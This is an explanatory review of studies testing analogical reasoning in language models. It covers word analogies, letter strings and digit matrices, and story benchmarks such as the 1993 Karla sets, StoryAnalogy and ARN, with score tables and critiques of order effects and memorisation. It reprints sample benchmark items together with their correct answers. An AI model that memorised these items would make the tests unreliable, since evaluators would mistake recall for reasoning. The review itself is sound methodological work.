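A model can sometimes choose the right answer without using the first pair. Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues (2023) investigated this in an early version of the study that Johnson and colleagues published under the same title two years later. The items came from a Dutch learning game in which 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved 872 analogies. Each item offered five answers, all associated with C.

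Johnson and colleagues first gave eight language models the full items. They then removed A and B, leaving only "C is to ..." and the five answers. For each model, they set aside the items it had solved from C alone and scored it on the rest. Guessing would give 20 percent.

| Model | Full items | C alone | Full items not solved from C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% |
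| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-3 | 55% | 31% | 47% |

Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on association. The middle column shows how well a model could do by association alone, but not that the model used association when it had the full item. Adults also got 57 percent right from C alone, which means many of the items were easy to guess.

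The last column suggests that the best models also used the relation. Claude's figures imply that it solved about 90 percent of the full items that it could also solve from C alone, and 80 percent of those it could not. Seven-year-olds scored only 15 percent on the second group, which is below chance and suggests that they were choosing the lures.

Johnson and colleagues also measured how strong each lure was by subtracting its similarity to C from the correct answer's similarity to C. All eight models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when the lures were stronger.

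These results describe models from 2024 and earlier. The newer models in Liu and colleagues' study still gave answers close to C. Of their answers, 89 percent were among the 0.1 percent of the vocabulary most similar to C, compared with 84 percent of people's answers. But that 0.1 percent is still about 2,200 words, and similarity to C didn't explain why raters preferred the models' answers. The models may narrow the candidates by their association with C and choose among them partly by the relation.

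### From words to strings of symbols

Association helps less when the answer isn't a word. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, asked students and language models to complete lists like this one:

- square → C C C
- rectangle → c c c
- circle → C C
- oval → ?

The expected answer is "c c". A rectangle is a stretched square and an oval is a stretched circle, and stretching the shape changes capitals to small letters. But a solver could ignore the words and complete the pattern in the letters, so Musker and colleagues also changed the lists in several ways. In the first experiment, 132 students each saw only one version.

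| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard list | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B did not differ significantly from students. |
| Same rows in a different order | All three models did significantly worse than students, whose scores held steady. |
| Extra row that doesn't fit, such as "pillow → A P" | Students and all three models dropped by about 25 points. |
| Strings without words | Students and GPT-4 scored about 90%, Claude about 80% and Llama about 50%. |
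| Unrelated words, such as "banana" and "fireplace" | Students dropped about 15 points from the standard list, Claude about 50 and GPT-4 up to 60. |
| Last word unrelated to the others | Compared with strings alone, students and Claude dropped about 50 points, GPT-4 about 80 and Llama about 40. |

GPT-4 and Claude could complete the strings when these appeared alone, but made mistakes when meaningless words accompanied them. Students mostly ignored obviously unrelated words, although only 14 students saw such lists. Students also made mistakes when only the last word was out of place, presumably because the earlier words had given them reason to look for a meaning.

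The best test of whether a solver carries over the relation between the words is a longer list:

- pants → H # H
- glove → X # X
- torso → V
- foot → Z
- head → M
- shirt → V # V
- hat → ?

In one item, the string paired with "shirt" repeats the letter paired with "torso" on either side of a #. A hat covers the head as a shirt covers the torso, so the string for "hat" should repeat the head's letter, M, in the same way, giving "M # M". The strings alone leave four plausible answers (H, X, Z # Z and M # M), so a solver that ignored the words would be right about a quarter of the time. Students and Claude got about 70 percent right, while GPT-4 and Llama got about 35 percent. Claude must therefore have used something like COVERS(hat, head) on many of these items.

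In a second experiment, the strings depended on properties of single words. An animal's string might have one symbol for each leg, with asterisks for mammals and exclamation marks for other animals. Gentner calls a property such as MAMMAL(x) an attribute, so this experiment tested whether solvers could identify the relevant attributes. Claude did about as well as students throughout. GPT-4 did poorly when it had to produce the right number of symbols, which Musker and colleagues attribute to trouble with counting.

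Asking Claude to reason step by step made little difference in either experiment. All three models are several generations old, so current models may not share their sensitivity to row order and unrelated words.

### Letter strings and digit matrices

Other tests don't use word meanings. Some use letter strings, the kind of puzzle that Copycat solves. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", most people change "i j k l" to "i j k m". Others use digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with one number missing. The rows of a simple one might be 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank.

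In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) found that GPT-3 did better than university students on both tasks. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the digit-matrix test with the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B and confirmed the main effects.

GPT-3 might have done well because the ordinary alphabet is common in its training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore introduced an invented alphabet and larger steps between letters, and GPT-3's performance fell. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rearranged between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. Each question listed the new alphabet in order. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent across all the alphabets and scored nearly the same on each. GPT-3 averaged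 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent, and both did much worse with unfamiliar alphabets.

Lewis and Mitchell also moved the blank in the digit matrices away from the bottom right corner. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's rose from 72 to 77 percent. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either score.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that rearranged alphabets mainly test counting. A solver has to locate positions in an unfamiliar list to find the letter two places after another. GPT-4 solved about 22 percent of their problems. A version that could write and run code performed at roughly the human level, but fell to about 22 percent when told not to use code. It used code only to convert letters into positions, and worked out the rest of the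 analogy without it.

Counting may not be the whole explanation. In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave short letter-string problems to adults, children aged seven to nine, and several models. Children scored 62 percent with the Latin alphabet and 67 percent with an invented list of symbols, while Claude 3.5 fell from 68 to 46 percent. Yet Claude did about equally well with every alphabet when asked directly which symbol came before or after another. It could find the neighbouring symbol but often failed to use it in an analogy. However, the models could give only very short answers, so they could not write out intermediate steps.

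The best current models have largely overcome the problem. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet, half using adjacent letters and half using letters two places apart.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
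| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5 percent that people scored in an earlier study on the problems with letters two places apart. Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet and six basic kinds of change, and they didn't give the models equal computing budgets. Even so, GPT-5.4's scores show that an unfamiliar alphabet is no longer a general obstacle for language models.

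### Why a perfect score says little about causes

A solver that matches every first-order relation perfectly but ignores what causes what could get full marks on the horse and the arrow, the hat and the head, and most letter strings. It would have to guess when given the story in which a beekeeper's refusal leads a miller to close a road, along with an analogy match and a first-order-only match, because both candidates contain a refusal, a closure and a loss.

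Harder symbol problems don't necessarily test higher-order relations. A digit matrix with three rules requires the solver to track three patterns, but the patterns can be independent of one another. Some problems do allow a higher-order description. In the row 2 4 6, the difference between the first two numbers equals the difference between the last two, which relates one relation to another. But a solver can also finish the row by adding 2 to 4. Webb and colleagues used four kinds of task in their original study and describe only the stories as depending on higher-order relations.

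The story tests still require first-order matching. A solver that can't match closing a road with shutting down a website can't match the causes of those events either. Failure on a symbol task is harder to interpret, because the solver may have lost count in a scrambled alphabet, and stories about beekeepers and drug firms don't require that kind of counting.

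## The two-story test of higher-order relations in language models

A researcher can test whether a language model responds to causes by showing it a source story and two candidates that contain much the same events, only one of which shares the source's causes. Webb and colleagues built such a test from 18 of the 1993 story sets. Students did better than GPT-3 on the stories, although GPT-3 did better than students at letter strings and digit matrices in the same study. Later models have matched people's average score on the stories, but researchers have found several ways to pick the right story without comparing causes.

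### Two candidates with the same events

Each source story has two pairs of candidates:

| Condition | Correct candidate | Incorrect candidate | Characters in the Karla set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Literal-similarity match | Surface match | An eagle and a sportsman |
| Far | Analogy match | First-order-only match | Two countries |

The two candidates in each condition have the same kind of characters, so a solver can't choose by looking at those.

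Webb and colleagues showed GPT-3 the source as "Story 1" and the candidates as "Story A" and "Story B". They asked which candidate was the better analogy to Story 1, or whether both were equally analogous. GPT-3 saw all 18 sources in both conditions, with each pair of candidates in both orders, for a total of 72 comparisons (18 × 2 × 2). Each comparison took place in a fresh session so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

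Fifty-four students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered the same question. Each saw every source once, in random order, with near candidates for half of the sources and far candidates for the other half. An answer of "equally analogous" counted as wrong.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 against the students

GPT-3 chose the correct story more often than chance in the near condition (p = .0039), but its result in the far condition fell just short of statistical significance (p = .065). The students were well above chance in both conditions, and 15 of them got every item right. GPT-4, which Webb and colleagues tried through the ChatGPT website, was almost perfect on near items and beat chance on far ones (p = .0039). The researchers concluded that larger models would probably become more sensitive to causes.

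The p-values reveal the scores behind them. There were 36 comparisons in each condition, and Webb and colleagues set chance at 50 percent. This was a strict choice, since a solver who picked at random among the three permitted answers would be right only a third of the time. For $k$ correct answers out of 36, where $k$ is more than half, the two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2 \sum_{i=k}^{36} \binom{36}{i} \frac{1}{2^{36}}.$$

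With 27 correct answers this gives .0039, while 26 would give .011 and 28 would give .0012. The other p-values also fit only one score each:

| Model and condition | Reported p | Score that fits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, near | .0039 | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| GPT-3, far | .065 | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| GPT-3, both conditions | .0005 | 51 of 72 (71%) |
| GPT-4, far | .0039 | 27 of 36 (75%) |

Webb and colleagues report that GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 0.37 times the students' odds. GPT-3 was right 51 times and wrong 21 times, so the students must have been right about 87 percent of the time.

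GPT-3 sometimes explained its choice, although only the choice was scored. For Karla, it correctly preferred the analogy match and explained that a protagonist offers an antagonist something valuable in exchange for a promise of peace. But this is also true of the first-order-only match, in which Zerdia sells Gagrach a supercomputer to obtain such a promise. In the near condition, GPT-3 said it rejected the surface match because the eagle dies at the end. A solver could notice that difference in events without considering what caused them. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but these two give no evidence that GPT-3 compared causes.

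### What 18 stories can establish

GPT-3's near and far scores differ by only three answers. The 95 percent confidence intervals mostly overlap, running from about 59 to 86 percent for near items and from 50 to 80 percent for far ones. The scores therefore don't show that GPT-3 is worse at far analogies, even though only one of the two results is statistically significant. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 on far items is also only three answers.

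Even these intervals assume that the 36 answers are independent, but the answers come from 18 stories, each used twice. If GPT-3 had given the same verdict on each far item whichever candidate came first, its 24 correct answers would amount to 12 correct items out of 18, and the p-value would be .24 instead of .065. A preference for one position has the opposite effect. A model that always answers "Story A" scores exactly 18 out of 36, so its score varies less than the binomial test assumes. To tell which problem applies to GPT-3, we would need its scores for each order, which Webb and colleagues did not provide.

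The result may also not hold for other stories. The students gave 972 answers, enough to establish how students handle these 18 sets, but that doesn't make the sets more representative. De Varda and colleagues enlarged the story collection to gain statistical power when they repeated the test with Mixtral-8x7B. They confirmed the direction and statistical significance of the original story results, so those results probably don't depend on a few unusual items.

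### The advantage of coming first

Lewis and Mitchell noticed in the original study's data that GPT-4 did better on far items when the correct story came first. They then retested the far items with a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and with 240 paid participants, who each answered six questions.

| Solver | Correct story first | Correct story second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original study | 16 of 18 (89%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
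| GPT-4, new run | 18 of 18 (100%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| People | 292 of 373 (78%) | 272 of 347 (78%) | 564 of 720 (78%) |

The order of the stories made no difference to people. In the new run, it changed GPT-4's result on five items, and each time GPT-4 was right only when the correct story came first. If order had no effect, five changes would all go the same way about one time in 16. That is weak evidence of an order effect by itself, but the original data show a gap of the same size in the same direction.

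A stricter way to score the test is to count an item as solved only if the model is right in both orders. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 18 items by this standard in the new run. In the original study it was right on 16 items in one order and 11 in the other, so it must have solved between 9 and 11. Someone guessing between the two stories would solve four or five. GPT-4 was therefore responding to the content of the stories, but less reliably than its total score suggests.

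The order of the candidates in a prompt can badly distort results if researchers don't control for it. In *Zero-shot Comparison of Large Language Models (LLMs) Reasoning Abilities on Long-text Analogies*, Combs, Bihl and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models to rank three candidates by how analogous they were to a source, using a different set of stories, published by Charles Wharton and colleagues in 1994. Nine models ranked the correct story first less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing, and one of them never did. But the correct story was always second or third in the prompt. A model that always ranked the first candidate highest would score zero, so these results may reflect position more than an inability to recognise analogies.

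### Correct stories that resemble their source

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often follows the source sentence by sentence, while the incorrect one doesn't. One source is about Julius, a mule who finds some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to get some to check. They are too high for him, and he is disappointed. In the correct far story, Cindy finds some records, suspects they are bad and wants to buy them to check. They cost too much, and she is disappointed. Apart from an irrelevant last sentence about Julius's dreams, both stories have six sentences, which match one to one.

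The incorrect story has only five sentences and presents events in a different order. Cindy wants the records, can't afford them, gets over her disappointment and then decides that they are probably boring anyway. A solver could therefore reject this story because its sentences don't line up with the source's, without noticing that Cindy's low opinion of the records plays a different part in the plot.

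To remove this clue, Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the 18 correct stories. Cindy's story, for example, became three sentences long. GPT-4's score fell from 31 to 26 out of 36 (86 to 72 percent), and people's fell from 564 to 503 out of 720 (78 to 70 percent).

People's drop is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4's drop looks larger, but it amounts to five answers, and Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to tell whether the model is more sensitive to wording than people are. GPT-4 also scored at least as high as people on both versions. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the original wording helps people than that it helps GPT-4.

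The rewriting may also have made the correct stories harder in other ways. The original gave Cindy's disappointment its own sentence, but the new version conveys it only with the word "sadly". The incorrect stories stayed the same. Cindy's new story still tells its events in the same order as the source. In the published examples, this order of telling distinguishes the correct story from the incorrect one, so it could still help a solver.

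Inani and colleagues measured how similar the stories were with BERT, a much smaller language model that can produce an embedding for a whole text. The source's embedding was closer to that of the correct story than to that of the other far candidate in 14 of 18 sets (78 percent). The margins were small, but the method doesn't require asking a model about analogies or having it reason about the plot.

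Comparing embeddings gives a useful baseline. It did as well as Lewis and Mitchell's paid participants on the same stories, and better than GPT-3. This doesn't prove that surface features alone are enough to find the answer, because BERT's embeddings depend on the order and context of words and could carry some information about causes. Counting shared words would be a cleaner check. Still, a model that scores 78 percent on this test may only be detecting a general resemblance between texts.

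### Scores with the order balanced

Inani and colleagues also gave the far items to four chat models from 2024. They asked each question 100 times, with the correct story first in half the runs. The models had to answer with only "Story A" or "Story B". In a second version, a model first wrote hints about the stories, which then became part of the question.

| Solver | Plain question | With hints |
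|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Students, from the original study | 84.7% | – |

The larger model in each family did better than the smaller one, and the two larger models performed about as well as students. Balancing the order prevents a model from gaining by always choosing the first story. But Inani and colleagues report only the average over both orders, so we can't tell how consistent the models were. GPT-4o's score of 82 percent could mean it was right about equally often in both orders, or 96 percent of the time with the correct story first and 68 percent with it second.

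The 1,800 answers per model also come from the same 18 stories. Repeating a question gives a more precise estimate of how a model responds to that story, but not to others. Getting one story wrong every time lowers a model's score by 5.6 points, more than twice GPT-4o's 2.4-point shortfall against the students.

The comparison also slightly disadvantages the students. They could answer that both stories were equally analogous, which counted as an error, whereas the models had to pick one and would be right half the time by guessing. If both groups could not tell which story was more analogous on 10 percent of the items, this difference alone would put the students about 5 percentage points behind the models.

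### Which GPT-3 score is correct

Inani and colleagues give GPT-3's score in the original study as 0.67 in their text and 0.75 in their table of results, and the version in the conference proceedings has the same discrepancy. Both numbers appear among the scores that fit the published p-values. GPT-3 got 67 percent on far items and 75 percent on near ones. All the items in the new experiment were far, so 0.67 is the right figure for comparison. (GPT-4 also scored 75 percent on far items, so the table may have picked up either number.)

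The smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, seem worse than a model released two years before them when its score is given as 75 percent, but they are roughly level with it at the corrected score of 67 percent.

### Whether the hints gave away the answer

The hints raised every model's score by 4 to 9 points. Inani and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can reason better when prompted to think about causes. They point out that the model wrote the hints without being told the correct answer.

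However, the hints contain an answer, so a model only has to agree with them. For the story of the teacher who burns down the principal's office, the printed hints say that the sailor in Story A is "similarly" motivated by an injustice and that the events in Story B feel out of order.

The prompt for writing hints, as printed, also puts the correct story in position A. In Lewis and Mitchell's run, GPT-4 got all 18 items right when the correct story came first. If other models also favour the first story, this fixed order would make their hints favour the correct story more often than their own judgement would justify.

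In half the final questions, the correct story should have been Story B. If the researchers reused the hints written for the original order, those hints would have pointed to the wrong letter, which should have lowered the scores. The scores rose, so perhaps the researchers produced new hints for each order, or the models followed the hints' description of the plot and ignored the letters. Inani and colleagues don't say which. It would be safer to have the model write hints about the source alone, before it sees either candidate. An improvement would then be much better evidence that attention to causes helps.

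### The items that models and people find hard

If models solved these problems as people do, they should find the same stories difficult. Inani and colleagues correlated each model's accuracy on the 18 items with the students' accuracy, once for the plain question and once with hints. Only one of the eight correlations was statistically significant, that for GPT-4o mini with the plain question (.53, p = .025). Given eight tests, that p-value isn't strong evidence. BERT's preferences didn't correlate with the students' accuracy (−.03).

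These correlations can't rule out a moderate similarity between models and people. With 18 items, a correlation has to exceed about .47 to reach significance. The best models also answered most items correctly nearly every time, which leaves little variation to correlate. Inani and colleagues suggest this is one reason hints lowered the correlation for three of the four models.

Four items were much harder for the models than for the students, including the story of Percy the mockingbird. A squirrel refuses Percy seeds because he sings badly. In the correct far story, Sam's mother refuses him a loan because his gift is junk. In the incorrect one, she complains that he has been wasting his time. Inani and colleagues suggest that the models lost track of why the mother was displeased.

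Another possible explanation is that Percy's story resembles Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The grasshopper sings all summer, and the ant refuses to feed him because he has been idle. Idleness is also the mother's reason in the *incorrect* story, so a model that fills in the familiar reason from the fable would choose wrongly.

At least two other sets have the same feature. The story of Julius and the pears resembles the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Cindy does much the same in the incorrect story when she decides that the records are boring. Karla's story resembles the fable of the eagle killed by an arrow that carries eagle feathers, and both incorrect stories in her set end with the victim's own gift helping the attacker. Familiarity with fables could therefore lower a model's score on these items. It could also lower people's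 scores, though the students did well on Percy.

### When characters compete with causes

The two-story test never requires a choice between a story with similar characters and one with similar causes. Both near candidates have characters like those in the source story, and neither far candidate does. A model could therefore get full marks and still choose a surface match over a true analogy if the two were offered together.

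Combs and colleagues gave the same 13 models 16 of the 1993 sets and asked them to rank the five variants in each set from most to least analogous to the source. They expected the literal-similarity match to rank first, followed by the analogy, surface, first-order-only and objects-only matches. People's average soundness and similarity ratings in the 1993 experiments follow the same order.

GPT-4 always put the literal-similarity match first and the first-order-only and objects-only matches last. But it ranked the surface match above the analogy match in 12 of the 16 sets. GPT-4o ranked each of the two second in eight sets. Ten of the 13 models gave the surface match a better average rank than the analogy match.

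The overall scores from this experiment are hard to interpret because the variants always appeared in the same order. A model that repeated that order would put three of the five variants in the expected place and score 60 percent. Only GPT-4 (70 percent) and GPT-4o (69 percent) did better. The models with web interfaces also answered all the sets in one chat, so their earlier rankings could have affected later ones.

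This criticism does not explain the preference for surface matches. The analogy match came second in the prompt and the surface match came fourth, so a model that followed the order of presentation would have ranked the analogy higher. GPT-4 ranked the surface match higher in most sets. In 2024, then, a model could usually pick the story with the right causes when similarity between characters didn't favor either story, but it still chose by the characters when they favored the other story.

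### Exposure to the stories in training

A model trained on the stories and their answers may have memorised which candidate is correct. This risk seemed fairly low for GPT-3. The stories were available in a spreadsheet that accompanied a 2020 inventory of analogy tests, but as far as Webb and colleagues knew, no web page contained them directly. They also gave GPT-3 parts of the stories to complete and found no sign that it had memorised them.

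A completion test detects only whether a model can recite a story. A model that fails it might still recognise which candidate belongs with which source. This risk has grown since, partly because researchers have published the test materials. The study of GPT-3 prints the complete Karla set with the correct and incorrect stories labelled. Inani and colleagues print two more sets with the labels "True Analogy" and "False Analogy", and Lewis and Mitchell put the original and rewritten stories online. Any model trained on recent web data could have seen both the questions and the answers.

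Rewriting the correct stories only partly protects the test against memorisation. The source and the incorrect story are still the published ones, so a model that recognises the incorrect story can choose the other by elimination. Inani and colleagues accept that memorisation could explain part of the advantage of larger models, but argue that the gains from hints suggest reasoning beyond it. This argument is weak because a model could also use memorised material when it writes the hints.

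Nobody has measured how much exposure contributes to the scores. Researchers could estimate it by writing new sets of stories to the same specification and comparing a model's accuracy on the old and new sets. They should also test people on both, in case the new stories are easier or harder.

### Models released in 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results of this test for models released in 2026. Recent studies of analogy have used other material. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) includes newer models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but it has them generate ten analogies for each source sentence instead of choosing between stories. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) uses narratives from a different collection. In their 2026 review, Donvito and Lieto still cite results for ChatGPT and GPT-3 on story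 analogies.

The published scores therefore come from models from 2022 to 2024, most of which answered at once. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out step-by-step prompts and models trained to reason, and Inani and colleagues allowed only a one-word answer to the final question. Current models can reason at length before answering and would probably get close to full marks on the 18 original items. That score would be weak evidence of analogical reasoning, because there are many other ways to reach it.

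### Controls for a sound version of the test

Each weakness in the published experiments suggests a control:

| Control | Finding that calls for it |
|---|---|
| Show each pair in both orders and report how often the solver is right in both | GPT-4 did better when the correct story came first. |
| Start a new session for every question | Some models ranked all the 1993 sets in one continuous chat. |
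| Use many more story sets and treat the set as the unit of analysis | A difference of three answers separated GPT-3's near and far scores. |
| Give people and models the same permitted answers | Students could say "equally analogous", but later models could not. |
| Make both candidates equally close to the source in wording, length and order of telling | Rewriting the correct stories lowered people's scores and probably GPT-4's. |
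| Report how well embeddings and word counts do on the same items | BERT embeddings favoured the correct story in 14 of 18 sets. |
| Have the model write any hints before it sees the candidates | The printed hints favoured one candidate by letter. |
| Write new stories and keep them unpublished until after the test | Several papers print the 1993 stories with their answers. |
| Include pairs that set a surface match against an analogy match | GPT-4 ranked the surface match higher in 12 of 16 sets. |

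The number of sets needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. To measure a score of about 85 percent to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, a researcher needs roughly 200 independent items. Eighteen items give a margin of about 16 points.

Another useful control is to ask the question without the source story. In the word-analogy tests, models could often find the right answer without seeing the first pair of words. Here, they could similarly pick the correct story without the source if the correct stories are more coherent or have more natural endings. A solver that sees only the two candidates should do no better than chance.

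The existing variants also allow a stronger check, in which the same two candidates appear with two different sources and the correct answer changes with the source. In the Karla set, the literal-similarity match can be one source, and the correct far candidate is then the analogy match. If the surface match is the source instead, the correct candidate is the first-order-only match, because those two stories share the same causes.

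A solver that prefers one candidate for any reason unrelated to the source, such as remembering the published answer or a fable, will get one of these two questions wrong. To get both right, it has to use the source, but it could do so by matching events or the order of telling. The reversed pairs would therefore need the same controls on wording and order as any other pairs.

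## Larger story benchmarks that set surface against structure

Eighteen story sets are too few to measure a model's score precisely, and solvers in the two-story test never have to choose between a story with matching characters and one with matching causes. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers built larger collections to solve one or both of these problems. Writing thousands of stories as carefully as Gentner's team wrote the Karla sets would take too long, so these researchers used crowd workers' ratings, proverbs or idioms to decide which stories match. As a result, "analogous" means something slightly different in each collection.

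### Rating objects and relations separately

Cheng, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *StoryAnalogy*, collected 24,388 pairs of very short stories, typically two sentences each. Experts on the team wrote 28 example pairs. GPT-3.5 then generated the rest, starting from science texts, everyday stories and word pairs. For each pair, five crowd workers rated how similar the objects and topics were, and five rated how similar the relations were, both from 0 to 3. The pair's analogy score is

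$$\alpha = \frac{\text{relation similarity}}{1 + \text{object similarity}}.$$

Applying the formula to three of the published pairs gives these scores:

| Pair | Objects | Relations | Analogy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stream becomes a river and keeps flowing. / A child becomes an adult and keeps growing. | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.75 |
| A man's memory is in fragments. / A man's memories are a confused mess. | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
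| A student absorbs knowledge from a book. / A cat hones its skills by chasing a mouse. | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.78 |

The formula follows Gentner's 1983 definition, in which an analogy shares many relations and few attributes. But the two memory stories, whose relations match perfectly, get almost the same score as the student and the cat, whose relations match poorly. The relation rating is therefore a better measure of shared structure than the analogy score.

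Even StoryAnalogy's relation rating combines several levels, because raters were told to consider relations between objects, logical connections between events, and the moral or purpose of the story. Two stories in which the same things happen for different reasons could still get a fairly high rating. The benchmark therefore separates objects from relations, but not first-order relations from higher-order ones.

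Judged against these ratings, text embeddings track analogy poorly. Similarity between OpenAI's embeddings correlated at .37 with the object ratings and .27 with the relation ratings, but at only .01 with the analogy score. Embeddings of the verbs alone correlated slightly better with the analogy score (.08) than those of the nouns alone (−.03). This fits Gentner's observation that verbs tend to express relations and concrete nouns tend to express attributes, though both correlations are tiny.

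### A wrong answer with the right nouns

Cheng and colleagues also made multiple-choice questions from pairs with similar relations and different objects. Each question offers one correct story, two random ones, and a wrong one with nouns like those in the source story. In one question, the source story is about acid in rainwater that breaks down rock and plants that grow in the rock. The correct answer is about seawater that erodes metal and corals that thrive on it. The wrong story with similar nouns is about plant roots that break up rock and plant acids that dissolve it.

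People got 85.7 percent of the questions right. The table shows what four language models chose, averaged over several versions of the prompt. The last column leaves out the random stories and gives the share of the remaining choices that were correct.

| Solver | Correct story | Similar nouns | Random stories | Correct, excluding random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
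| FlanT5-xxl | 45.4% | 37.2% | 17.4% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.1% | 55.8% | 7.1% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 32.4% | 59.5% | 8.1% | 35% |
| LLaMa-65B | 28.6% | 59.7% | 11.7% | 32% |

ChatGPT's overall score is close to chance, but the model was not guessing. It rejected the random stories easily and then preferred the lure to the correct story by nearly two to one. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and their choices fit the later finding that GPT-4 usually ranked a surface match above an analogy match. (With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 44.2 percent and ChatGPT 35.8. Donvito and Lieto give these two scores the wrong way round.)

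The lures are less controlled than Gentner's surface matches because Cheng and colleagues selected them by their nouns, without fixing which events they shared with the source. The lure about plant roots also contains an acid that dissolves rock, so it shares a first-order relation as well as objects. Other lures may share only objects.

Solvers may also be able to identify the correct answers from their wording. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, point to a source in which a judge "made a sentence for the crime". In the correct answer, a doctor "made a diagnosis of the disease", so a solver could find it by matching the grammar. In a preliminary experiment, they turned each story into a graph of who does what to whom and compared the graphs. This method got about 60 percent of the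 questions right, which they take as evidence that the questions depend heavily on grammar. The evidence is ambiguous, because such graphs also record predicates and their arguments, which people should match according to Gentner's theory.

### Proverbs as labels

Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues (2023) used longer stories and a different criterion for matching them in *ARN* (Analogical Reasoning on Narratives). The stories come from an earlier collection in which each one illustrates a proverb. Each of the 1,096 questions has a source story and two candidates, and the correct candidate is the one that illustrates the same proverb as the source. Random guessing gets half of the questions right on average.

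The benchmark also classifies each candidate as near or far, depending on how much its surface elements resemble those of the source. This produces four categories:

| Category | Correct story | Incorrect story | Result of choosing by surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near–far | Resembles the source | Differs from it | Right |
| Near–near | Resembles the source | Resembles it | Depends on small differences |
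| Far–far | Differs from the source | Differs from it | Depends on small differences |
| Far–near | Differs from the source | Resembles it | Wrong |

Unlike the two-story test, ARN's far–near questions require a solver to reject the story with the familiar setting. Simply comparing embeddings picked the correct story in 78 percent of the 18 sets of older stories that Inani and colleagues used, but an embedding baseline got only 1 percent of the far–near questions right.

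In the original results, models did about as well as people on near analogies, but GPT-4 scored below chance on far ones when it had no worked examples. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised models' scores on far analogies but lowered them on near ones. Petersen and colleagues note in their review that people also generally find far analogies harder, but a below-chance score means that something was pulling the model towards the wrong story. These results date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

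### A shared moral without shared events

Two stories can illustrate the same proverb without having the same events or causes. In one ARN story, a pastor spends his time preaching to others and neglects his own children, who grow up as unbelievers. In the story that counts as analogous to it, a devout father takes his children to worship and passes on his faith. The central events could be encoded like this:

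- **Pastor:** CAUSE[NEGLECT(pastor, children), REJECT(children, faith)]
- **Father:** CAUSE[TEACH(father, children), ACCEPT(children, faith)]

Both statements contain CAUSE, but they can't match under parallel connectivity, because neglecting children would have to correspond to teaching them, and rejecting a faith to accepting it. Encoded this way, the stories share a parent, some children and a religion, but not events or causal structure. In Gentner's terms, the "correct" answer is close to an objects-only match.

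A defender of the item could say that both stories follow from one rule: the more a parent teaches a faith, the more likely the children are to hold it. The stories would match if this rule were encoded as a relation between two quantities, but so would a story and its opposite. ARN treats that kind of match as wrong in another item, where Johnny has too much work, keeps going and gets a raise. The incorrect candidate is also set at work, but the hard work ends in rejection. The correct candidate is about a woman who recovers from a breakup and finds a lasting relationship. The proverb determines the answer in both items, so an opposite outcome rules out the candidate in Johnny's item but not in the pastor's.

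Khojasteh and colleagues found a third pattern, in which only the outcome has to match and the events leading up to it hardly matter. They argue that inferring a story's message is different from aligning its events, although an analogy may help a reader find the message. Their evidence includes contradictory answers from the model Qwen3-8B. It rejected a candidate story as the opposite of the source when given the full text of both. It chose the same candidate when given the stories as lists of events, citing their shared structure even though it identified the endings as opposite.

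The terminology makes this difference easy to miss. An early version of ARN's abstract used the term "higher-order mappings", which the published version changed to "system mappings". A proverb is higher-order only in the everyday sense that it is more general than the story, not in Gentner's sense. A high score on far–near questions therefore shows that a solver can look past the setting to find a common message, but not that it compared what caused what in the stories.

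### Longer stories and longer lists

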